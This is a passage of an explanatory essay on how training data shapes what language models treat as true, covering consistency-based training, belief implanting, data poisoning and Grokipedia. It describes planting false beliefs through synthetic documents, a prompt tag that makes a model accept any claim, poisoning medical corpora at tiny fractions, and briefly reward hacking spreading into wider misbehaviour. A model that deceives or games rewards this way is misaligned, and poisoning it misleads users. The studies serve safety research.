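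*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims that changing only the training data can break the curse, even in a one-layer model. Most of these experiments use small models, so they are weak evidence of how often current chat assistants fail this way.

### How Deductive Closure Training works

If training on a statement doesn't teach a model what follows from it, a developer can write out the consequences and train on them too. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) use the model itself to write them. They want the model to be *coherent*, meaning it doesn't give high probability to two incompatible statements, and *complete*, meaning that if it gives high probability to a statement, it also gives high probability to whatever follows from that statement.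 The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect *seed* statements. They can come from a trusted source, or the model can generate them.
2. Prompt the model to write several implications of each seed and several statements that contradict it. In an optional extra step, the model checks each of these and discards the ones that don't really follow from the seed or contradict it.
3. Estimate how likely each statement is to be true. The model sees some examples labelled "true" or "false", followed by the new statement, and the program compares the probabilities that it gives to the two labels.
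4. Find the most probable consistent way of labelling the seed and its related statements as true or false. If the seed is true, its implications must be true and the statements that contradict it must be false. If the seed is false, the others can be either.
5. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

In step 4, the score of a set of labels is the product of the probabilities of the individual labels:

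$$\text{score} = \prod_j p(\text{label}_j \mid \text{statement}_j)$$

Suppose the model generates the seed "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and gives it a 0.6 probability of being true. It then writes two statements that contradict the seed: "Canberra is the capital of Australia", rated 0.8, and "The capital of Australia is an inland city", rated 0.7. The model rates each of the three statements as more likely true than false, but they can't all be true.

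| Sydney (0.6) | Canberra (0.8) | Inland (0.7) | Score | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.336 | no |
| true | false | false | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.036 | yes |
| false | true | true | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224 | yes |

Three other combinations also reject the seed, but they all score lower. The procedure therefore rejects the Sydney statement and trains the model on the other two, which corrects the model's mistake without any outside information.

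The same arithmetic can also replace a truth with a falsehood. Suppose the model has learned mostly from the holiday blogs and rates its seed, "Canberra is the capital of Australia", at 0.6. It rates the contradicting statements "Sydney is the capital of Australia" at 0.8 and "The capital of Australia is on the coast" at 0.7. Keeping the seed again scores 0.036 and rejecting it scores 0.224, so the model trains on two falsehoods.

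Generating more statements wouldn't necessarily help. A third contradicting statement rated 0.7 would raise the odds for the false answer from about 6 to 1 to about 15 to 1. As with the copied blog, the method treats the ratings as independent evidence even if they all come from the same mistaken belief.

Another weakness is that the procedure compares each generated statement only with the seed. If the seed names Sydney as Australia's capital, the model might write one contradicting statement that names Canberra and another that names Melbourne. If the model rates both above 0.5 and the program rejects the seed, both go into the training set even though they contradict each other.

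When the seeds come from a trusted source, the program fixes them as true and discards whatever conflicts with them. The result then depends on the source and on how well the model recognises implications and contradictions.

### What the experiments found

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, so the scores are now of historical interest. The main test was CREAK, in which the model labels claims about people, places and other entities as true or false. In the following versions, the model generated all the training statements.

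| Method | Statements generated | Correct labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with four examples, no training | none | 71.7 |
| Training on seeds rated likely to be true | 93 | 80.0 |
| Full method, with implications and contradictions | 586 | 83.5 |
| Full method without the consistency step | 586 | 77.5 |
| Full method with the optional check | 313 | 83.7 |

The consistency step clearly mattered when the training set included implications and contradictions. But training on the seeds alone produced more than two thirds of the improvement over prompting, and its score was not significantly lower than the full method's. Much of the benefit therefore came from training the model on its own confident claims, without any reasoning about how they relate.

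The pattern was the same on 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". With prompting alone, the model labelled both claims true in 34.4% of pairs. The full method reduced this to 19.2%, but training on the seeds alone reduced it almost as much, to 20.4%. After the full method, the model labelled both claims correctly in only 49.6% of pairs.

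The method helped more with the reversal curse. Here the seeds were facts supplied to the method, and the table shows the percentage of reversed questions the model answered correctly.

| Facts in training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Deductive Closure Training |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity, then parent | 2.2 | 48.3 |
| Person, then description | 3.7 | 10.7 |
| Description, then person | 3.0 | 15.7 |

The prompt called for implications in general without mentioning reversal, and the model often wrote trivial ones instead, such as "Jennifer Lawrence has a mother". It reversed only 6% of the statements that a person has some property.

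Some of what the model wrote did not follow from the seed. When Akyürek and colleagues examined 100 implications and contradictions for CREAK, they judged 74 to be valid. The optional check kept 33 of the 100, of which 27 were valid. In a test of updating a model with made-up facts, one fact was that the basketball player Chauncey Billups is associated with pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland. The model generated the "implication" that he was born in Finland, which is plausible but doesn't follow. Only about a third of the generated statements in that test were strict logical implications, so the method extends a set of facts with guesses as well as deductions.

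### What the guarantee requires

Akyürek and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the method does not make a model's answer to a question worse. The proof covers a simplified version in which each seed produces one implication, there is no consistency step, and the model trains to convergence on an unlimited number of seeds. Both the seeds and the implications are questions with answers. For a particular question $q$ with the right answer $a^*$, the conditions are:

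- Whenever a seed leads the model to generate $q$, the seed's own answer is right with a probability of at least $p^*$.
- Seeing a related question with its right answer raises the model's average probability of answering $q$ correctly from $p(a^*\mid q)$ to at least $p(a^*\mid q)/p^*$.

After training, the model's probability of answering $q$ correctly is an average over all the seeds that could have led to $q$. Ignoring every case in which the seed's answer was wrong can only lower this average. The remaining cases have a combined weight of at least $p^*$, so

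$$p_{\text{after}}(a^*\mid q) \;\ge\; p^* \times \frac{p(a^*\mid q)}{p^*} \;=\; p(a^*\mid q)$$

For example, suppose the seeds are right 80% of the time and the model answers $q$ correctly 40% of the time. A correct related example must then raise the model's accuracy on $q$ to at least 50% to guarantee that it still scores at least 40% after training. If the example raises its accuracy to 70%, the guaranteed minimum is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%.

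These conditions are reasonable for topics the model already knows well, but they are likely to fail for popular misconceptions, where its confident seeds may be wrong. The proof also leaves out the consistency step, so the guarantee depends on the seeds being mostly right and on correct examples helping the model answer related questions, rather than on the model agreeing with itself.

### Looking for truth inside the model

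An earlier method uses consistency to find out what a model represents as true, without changing the model. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, called it *contrast-consistent search*. It trains a linear probe, like those that Marks and Tegmark used, but without any true or false labels. The researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and record the model's hidden state after the answer "Yes" and again after "No". The probe converts these states into two probabilities, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

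$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could make this term zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises that. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, and outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 0.0001.

Properties other than truth can satisfy these requirements. If each prompt also mentions what a character believes, a probe can detect whether the character agrees with each answer. It can give 0.99 to one answer and 0.01 to the other, so its loss is near zero whether or not the character is right. Russell objected to the coherence theory on similar grounds. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that contrast-consistent search can pick out features like the character's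 agreement instead of truth. They also suggest that the consistency loss may contribute little to the method's success, and that much of it comes from simply comparing the "Yes" and "No" states.

*Internal coherence maximisation*, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, demands more than consistency. It searches for true or false labels for a whole set of claims, choosing labels that the model can predict from one another. The score is

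$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims}) \;-\; I$$

where $y_i$ is the label of claim $x_i$, $I$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. Finding the best labels exactly isn't feasible for more than about a thousand claims. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and then repeatedly labels or relabels one claim and fixes any contradictions that this causes. It keeps every change that raises the score and, especially early on, some that lower it.

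Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the labels. The percentages below show how many new examples the models judged correctly. For the last task, the comparison in the right-hand column used crowdworkers' labels, which are less reliable than an answer key.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
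| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question correct? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

These results are impressive for a method that uses no labels. TruthfulQA is old enough that its answers may have been in Llama's training data, and Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether they were. But they point out that the method also worked on newer, private data for training a chat assistant.

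Logical consistency played a minor part, and removing it made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse. Consistency was essential for comparing replies, but only because the algorithm otherwise tended to give every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the success to mutual predictability, which resembles a requirement of coherence theorists that is stronger than consistency: that propositions support one another.

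The labels can only reflect ideas that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing. Training on the method's labels gave better results than training on correct labels with the same number of random errors added, probably because the method's mistakes fit the model's own understanding. Such mistakes are hard to find by looking for incoherence.

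In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on harder data. They used contrast-consistent search and a method related to internal coherence maximisation that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples guided by its previous labels. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt for a maths problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. When the task was to identify which of politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods' scores were also about as confident for normative political claims as for arithmetic, although the researchers wanted intermediate scores for claims with no agreed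 answer.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of when and why these methods work. It treats debate between models, repeated relabelling and internal coherence maximisation as ways of making a model's answers more probable as a group, and argues that they succeed when the pretrained model already approximates the process that produces the correct answers well. Coherence therefore helps to extract information that the model gained in pretraining. This agrees with the conditions in Akyürek and colleagues' proof.

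### How much consistency to ask for

Making a large corpus completely consistent is infeasible. Semnani and colleagues' figures imply that Wikipedia contains about 2.4 billion atomic facts, which form about 3 billion billion pairs. A program that compared a million pairs per second would need about 90,000 years. It would also miss contradictions that arise only among three or more statements, such as "Ann is taller than Bob", "Bob is taller than Carol" and "Carol is taller than Ann". There are $2^n$ ways to label $n$ statements as true or false, so even 300 statements have more possible labellings than the observable universe has atoms. Practical systems check only a small set of related statements at a time. Deductive Closure Training compares a seed with a few related statements, and Cyc requires consistency only within each microtheory.

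Two philosophical puzzles suggest that full consistency may be the wrong goal even for someone with unlimited computing power. Henry Kyburg described the *lottery paradox* in 1961. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it is reasonable to believe of each one that it will lose. But these 1,000 beliefs together imply that no ticket will win.

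The *preface paradox*, which David Makinson published in 1965, arises without a lottery. A careful author believes every statement in her book because she has checked each one, but in the preface she apologises for the errors that surely remain. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet she would be less reasonable if she left out the apology to be consistent. Wikipedia has a similar disclaimer, which states that it does not guarantee the validity of its contents.

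A procedure that enforces consistency across the whole set can go badly wrong in such cases. If we apply the scoring rule from step 4 to the lottery and the model is certain that one ticket will win, every consistent set of labels includes a winner. All 1,000 choices score the same, so the program has to pick one at random. If the model is only 99% sure that there will be a winner, the best-scoring conclusion is that every ticket will lose, because rejecting one statement with a probability of 99% hurts the score less than rejecting one with a probability of 99.9%.

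The usual reply is to replace true and false with probabilities and require only *probabilistic coherence*, which means that they follow the laws of probability. Each ticket can then have a 99.9% chance of losing even though one is certain to win, because the 1,000 chances of winning add up to 1. The author can also be 99% sure of each statement and nearly certain that the book contains a mistake. Long deductions are still as risky as they were with Cyc's default rules. A conclusion that follows from two premises with a probability of 99% each has a probability of at least 98%, but with 100 such premises that minimum falls to zero, so the full deductive closure of a large set of likely statements may contain many falsehoods.

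Akyürek and colleagues mention a probabilistic version of their method as a possible extension. In the Sydney example, it would add up the scores of all the consistent sets of labels and give the seed a probability of 0.036/(0.036 + 0.4), or about 8%, instead of rejecting it outright. But it would still count related ratings as independent evidence, and in the reversed example it would give the true statement about Canberra the same 8%.

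There is a good argument that probabilistic coherence helps accuracy. The model's ratings of 0.6 for Sydney and 0.8 for Canberra are incoherent, because Australia has only one capital and the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Lowering both by 0.2 makes them add up to exactly 1. One way to measure inaccuracy is to square the difference between each probability and the truth (1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one) and add up the results.

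| Actual capital | Inaccuracy of 0.6 and 0.8 | Inaccuracy of 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Canberra | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Another city | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The coherent probabilities are more accurate whichever city is the capital. Bruno de Finetti proved that, by this measure, every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible case. Finding such an alternative exactly for a large set of statements is at least as hard as checking the statements for contradictions, but a model can still benefit from small local corrections.

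However, the improvement doesn't depend on which city is the capital, so it can't reveal which one is. If the model had started with 0.8 for Sydney and 0.6 for Canberra, the same correction would give 0.6 and 0.4, and the model would still answer "Sydney".

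## Synthetic documents: teaching a trained model new facts, true and false

Making a model consistent with itself can't teach it a fact it lacks, so a developer has to supply the fact. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that assume a chosen claim is true, and the developer trains another model on them. EntiGraph and Active Reading similarly generated text, but from existing documents, whereas synthetic document fine-tuning can start from any claim, including a false one.

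Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the method to implant 24 false claims. AI safety researchers have practical reasons to do this, such as replacing dangerous knowledge with harmless errors. The experiments also test whether anything in the training process makes falsehoods hard to implant. The claims fell into four groups.

| Kind of claim | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
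|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | News reports in the training data |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

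Each claim came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. A language model expanded each description into 40,000 documents about 500 tokens long. The researchers then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

They compared this with two methods that take less compute. One was a system prompt, a text that the model receives before every conversation, written to make the claim as convincing as possible. The other was AlphaEdit, which directly changes selected parameters to replace one answer with another, such as changing the right temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

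### Three measures of belief

Slocum and colleagues say that a model believes an implanted claim deeply to the extent that the claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. This definition avoids the question of whether a model has beliefs in the human sense. The researchers measured depth of belief in three ways.

- Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. After training on the false baking temperature, for example, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
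- Robustness is whether the claim survives scrutiny. The researchers told the model that its recent training contained something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.
- Internal representation is whether linear probes for truth, like those of Marks and Tegmark, classify the implanted claim as true.

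Direct editing did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest. Prompted models used the claim in related tasks about as readily as models trained on documents did, but often abandoned it when challenged. The trained models usually kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the challenger by citing details from the invented world. Letting a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model reason for longer made almost no difference, and it reversed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

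Ordinary truth probes classified most of the claims as true after either prompting or training. But prompted models abandoned the same claims under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence of belief. Slocum and colleagues therefore devised a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in an 8-billion-parameter Llama and trained probes to tell them apart, testing each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

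Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not represent the claim as false. The probe could instead be picking up traces of the generated documents' style, since they contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

### Which claims took hold

Training worked better for claims that conflicted less with what the model already knew. The probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions before training predicted about 60% of the variation in success between claims on most measures. For the egregious claims, the effect of training was fragile. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

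The success with recent events can't all be credited to training. The researchers had picked surprising real events and implanted the claim that they didn't happen, so the original model often agreed with the false version before any training. The scores also leave out answers too ambiguous to classify.

The resistance to egregious claims comes from earlier training, so it would presumably protect an error that the model learned first just as well as a truth. There was little other sign that the model resisted doubtful claims. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and this made no difference to what the model learned. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' source tags did affect learning, but those tags had a record of agreeing or disagreeing with other training text. In the synthetic documents, agreement with one another and a clear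 statement of the claim mattered most. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for tasks that used the claim indirectly.

The researchers put a notice at the top of every document warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed the false parts. Both notices weakened belief in the egregious claims but made little or no difference to belief in the more plausible ones, even though the models easily recognised the documents as untrustworthy when asked.

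This result bears on sentences such as "My uncle says that the capital of Australia is Sydney", which are true but contain a falsehood. It suggests that a model can learn a claim without learning the attribution or warning around it, so adding an accurate warning to a false document may not make it harmless. The test was severe, however, because a model was trained on 40,000 documents supporting each claim and few or none contradicting it, whereas a real corpus usually contains the correct version as well.

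One kind of frame did work, an instruction at the start of each training conversation to pretend that a set of false facts was true. When the researchers removed the instruction, the trained model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that the training changed a role the model can play without changing its ordinary answers, which fits Joshi and colleagues' idea of personas. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document, outside a conversation.

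### Effects on other knowledge

If a model learns a claim the way people do, its related beliefs should change too. A smaller experiment tested this with three egregious claims on Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. It used the output of a truth probe as the probability the model gives to a statement. One claim was that the result of a mathematical expression depends on where in the world someone calculates it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probability of this claim rose from 0.40 to 0.94. The average probability of statements that the claim supports rose from 0.44 to 0.60, while the average for their negations fell from 0.54 to 0.28.

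False baking instructions had less effect on related statements. In the same model, the probability of the instructions themselves rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but that of related statements hardly changed. In the smaller model, the probability of related statements rose from 0.48 to 0.75, but statements about unrelated subjects were affected too. A model can therefore learn a claim without learning what follows from it, as in the reversal curse.

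The probe also became worse at separating plainly true statements from plainly false ones, such as "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". In the larger model, the gap between the probe's average outputs for the two groups shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the implanted claim. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so falsehood may not be the cause. Training on any narrow, unfamiliar kind of text might shrink the gap.

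*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) gives clearer evidence of damage. The experiments tested whether 8-billion-parameter models could tell real entities from fictional ones. Models trained on documents about a single false claim became much worse at this, both with famous fictional entities, such as Hogwarts, and with invented ones that were in no model's training data.

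Sutradhar and Roger also trained one model to accept any claim in a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned it on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact in the tag before it, and added some true facts so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. They tested the model with new false claims. On simple questions, the original model acted on the claim without citing the prompt in 9% of its answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The model kept most of its ability to tell real entities from fictional ones, but when challenged, it gave up the claims more easily than models trained on a single claim did. It had apparently learned a general habit of treating the tag's contents as known, whether true or false.

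Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated factual claims and note that value judgements might behave differently. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) comes closer to testing a value judgement. The researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama on about 56,000 documents that present *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find those flaws. They hoped that a model that later learned to exploit such flaws would not misbehave in other ways. The paper reports that the documents did not prevent this wider misbehaviour.

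### How a model gains and loses a fact in pretraining

Fine-tuning adds facts to a finished model through concentrated training, whereas in pretraining a fact may appear once and then not again for billions of tokens. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens between those appearances. The researchers resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They inserted passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that the facts could not have been in the model's earlier training data.

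After every training step, they measured the log probability $\ell$ that the model gave to key phrases in three kinds of test sentence: exact copies of sentences in the passage, paraphrases of them, and sentences that required combining several parts of the passage. Each encounter with a passage raised the log probability almost at once, most for the copies and least for the combinations. It then fell again as training continued on other text. The share of the gain that remains $t$ steps after the last peak is

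$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t) - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

If the log probability was −10 before the first encounter, −6 at the peak and −8 some time later, half of the gain remains.

Plotted against the logarithm of $t$, this share fell in a roughly straight line. The model therefore forgot about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. (Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but a straight line on such a plot is strictly a logarithmic decline.)

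Repeating an identical passage ten times produced larger gains than ten paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two methods had similar results. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each encounter than the 1-billion-parameter one, but a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per encounter than one pretrained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that longer training on larger corpora helps because the model is exposed to more facts more often, not because it gets better at learning them.

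Gains can add up only if the model sees the fact again before the last gain has disappeared. Chang and colleagues infer that there is a *learnability threshold*, a maximum interval between appearances of a fact. If the appearances are further apart, the fact never becomes probable enough to show up in the model's answers, however long pretraining lasts. The threshold probably varies between facts, for example with how much related material the corpus contains. It also depends on training settings such as batch size. With batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, the estimated number of tokens before a gain vanished was dozens of times smaller.

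Rare facts therefore fare worse than in the birthday example, because a real model may also forget many of the people who appear only once. This process doesn't depend on truth either, since OLMo learned the inserted passages even though they were all fiction. A model will learn a false claim that is repeated often enough, and even an accurate corpus would have to repeat its rare facts for the model to retain them.

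### When true facts make a model less accurate

Developers often fine-tune a base model on questions with correct answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters if the model already knows those answers. They fine-tuned a medium-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 on questions built from Wikidata triples. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples and sorted the facts by how often it answered correctly.

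- *Highly known*: its most probable answer was right every time.
- *Maybe known*: its most probable answer was right some of the time.
- *Weakly known*: its most probable answer was never right, but answers sampled at random sometimes were.
- *Unknown*: it never gave the right answer. This group made up 36% of the questions.

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal numbers of facts from each group and tested the copies on other questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best point in training and after 50 passes through the data.

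| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, best point | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes of fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, the model gave wrong answers to over 40% of the questions it had previously always got right, even though every statement in the fine-tuning data was as accurate as Wikidata. The damage came late in training because the model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones. Stopping at the best point avoided most of it, as did removing the unfamiliar facts from a training set that mixed both kinds.

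To separate the two effects, Gekhman and colleagues fitted a formula to mixtures of known and unknown facts:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the fractions of the facts in the fine-tuning set that are known and learned, and unknown and learned, where "learned" means the model has learned to answer them. When half the facts are unknown, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by $8.3 \times 0.5$, or about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes.

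Gekhman and colleagues propose that when a model trains on answers it has no stored basis for, it learns the facts but also learns to produce answers without such a basis. The spread of errors to other kinds of question supports this explanation. For example, training on unfamiliar locations made the model worse at naming the founders of organisations. But *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points to evidence for another mechanism, in which names from newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. Both mechanisms could operate at once.

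If the habit explanation is right, changing the training answers should help. When the researchers replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and more training no longer reduced that accuracy. Overall, it answered about 36% of the questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% and 57% for the model trained on the real answers. As is usual with abstention, the model gave fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

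These results come from one model and from short answers, but similar findings exist for longer passages, where a developer can fine-tune on verified text or on the model's own writing. In three subject areas, fine-tuning on generated text that the model itself judged to be factual often gave the best results. It worked better than using generated text that verified sources supported, and better than using verified text, even when the verified text was filtered by the model's judgement.

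This complicates efforts to make training data true, because the best fine-tuning text can be text that the model already treats as true, and an unfamiliar truth may do more harm than good. Deductive Closure Training had a similar result, with most of its improvement coming from training on the model's own confident claims. The conflict is smaller if the two stages of training serve different purposes. Pretraining supplies most of the facts, and fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to use them, so the case for accurate text is strongest in pretraining. But choosing fine-tuning text by the model's own judgement will preserve its mistakes, because that judgement depends on the facts it has absorbed.

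Models also seem able to learn unfamiliar facts after pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues gave each fact as a single question and answer, repeated in every training pass, whereas Slocum and colleagues used thousands of varied documents per claim. The second method works much better for implanting a claim, but it had side effects of its own, such as the confusion between real and fictional entities.

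### False medical text

Slocum and colleagues knew which falsehoods to look for because they had deliberately implanted them, but a developer who trains on web text doesn't know which false claims it contains. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues studied how much medical misinformation in a pretraining corpus is enough to do harm. They found that replacing only 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, with misinformation made the resulting models more likely to make harmful medical errors. Misinformation that makes up a tiny share of a whole corpus can still be a large share of its text about one subject.

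The affected models did as well as unaffected ones on the standard medical tests. These tests sample a broad range of knowledge, so a model can pass them and still be wrong about a few treatments. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the training text was free of false claims.

Alber and colleagues also tested a program that extracts the medical claims from a model's answer and looks for each one in a biomedical knowledge graph. It caught about 92% of the harmful content, and the published scores imply that roughly a fifth of its warnings were false alarms. The check doesn't depend on why the model made the error, so it works even when nobody can find the bad text in the corpus. But it treats any claim with no match in the graph as suspect, which is a form of the closed-world assumption. It would therefore flag a correct new finding the same way as a dangerous falsehood until somebody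 added the finding to the graph.

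## Grok and Grokipedia: using a model to correct the written record

Alber and colleagues' program caught false medical claims after a model had made them. A more ambitious idea is to have a model correct the text before anyone trains on it. In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, announced that Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain the model on the result. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok* quotes his complaint that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage". He also asked users of X, his social network, to post "divisive facts" for the training, meaning statements that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true".

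No public evidence shows that xAI has trained a Grok model on a rewritten corpus. The company has released newer models since the announcement, and *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) describes Grok's training data as undisclosed, so outsiders can't rule it out. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes, is the closest thing to the plan that anyone can examine.

### Grokipedia's first year

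Grokipedia launched on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles. Musk said on a podcast that his team had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", using the rest of the internet to fix mistakes and supply context. *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025) reports that many articles are labelled "Fact-checked by Grok". Readers can't edit the articles, but they can suggest changes for Grok to approve or reject.

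Other companies' chatbots soon began citing Grokipedia. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had used it nine times in answering more than a dozen questions. According to Muntinga's *Guardian research* (2026), this happened mostly on obscure subjects, such as the pay of Iran's Basij militia. Some details GPT-5.2 took from Grokipedia about the historian Richard Evans were demonstrably false. Anthropic's Claude also cited the site, on subjects such as petroleum production and Scottish ales. A chatbot can cite a page without having trained on it, so these tests don't show that Grokipedia has entered any model's training corpus.

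Grokipedia's articles then stopped changing. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions after April. For example, SpaceX went public on 12 June, and several readers' requests to add this to the company's article were still pending in August. The researchers also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text.

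A mass rewrite on 14 March apparently broke the links between earlier suggested edits and the passages they referred to, and the site then relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected. Nine of ten approved changes to the article on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them.

Updates resumed in late September 2026, though only partially at first. Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti* reports that Grok had just rechecked the sources of the Barack Obama article but had last checked those of the Honolulu article about seven months earlier. ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026) describes a redesign at the end of September.

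### What Grok copied and what it changed

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 99.8% of Grokipedia's original articles within three days of its launch and compared them with Wikipedia. (Triedman works part-time for a branch of the foundation that runs Wikipedia.) Of these articles, 56% carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice were also copies. The article on the Mejia power station in India repeats Wikipedia's opening word for word, leaving the mistake "Commissioned on 1996" uncorrected.

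In November 2025, Mohammadi and Yasseri compared 17,790 Grokipedia articles with their Wikipedia counterparts, chosen from Wikipedia's most-edited pages (*Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, 2026). About a third of the Grokipedia articles were near-copies. The rest were longer and much harder to read than Wikipedia's versions, and had 21 references per 1,000 words, compared with Wikipedia's 35.

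The quality of the sources also fell. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cite at least one website that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Using Wikipedia's own blacklist favours Wikipedia, but independent ratings of websites gave a similar result. Grokipedia had 12,522 citations to sites with very low ratings, although these were only 0.03% of the total.

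A citation can also fail to support the sentence it follows. Grok copied Wikipedia's article on the singer Feist and added that her father died in May 2021, citing a magazine article from 2017. The added sentence may well be true, but readers can't verify it from an article published before the reported death.

### How accurate the articles are

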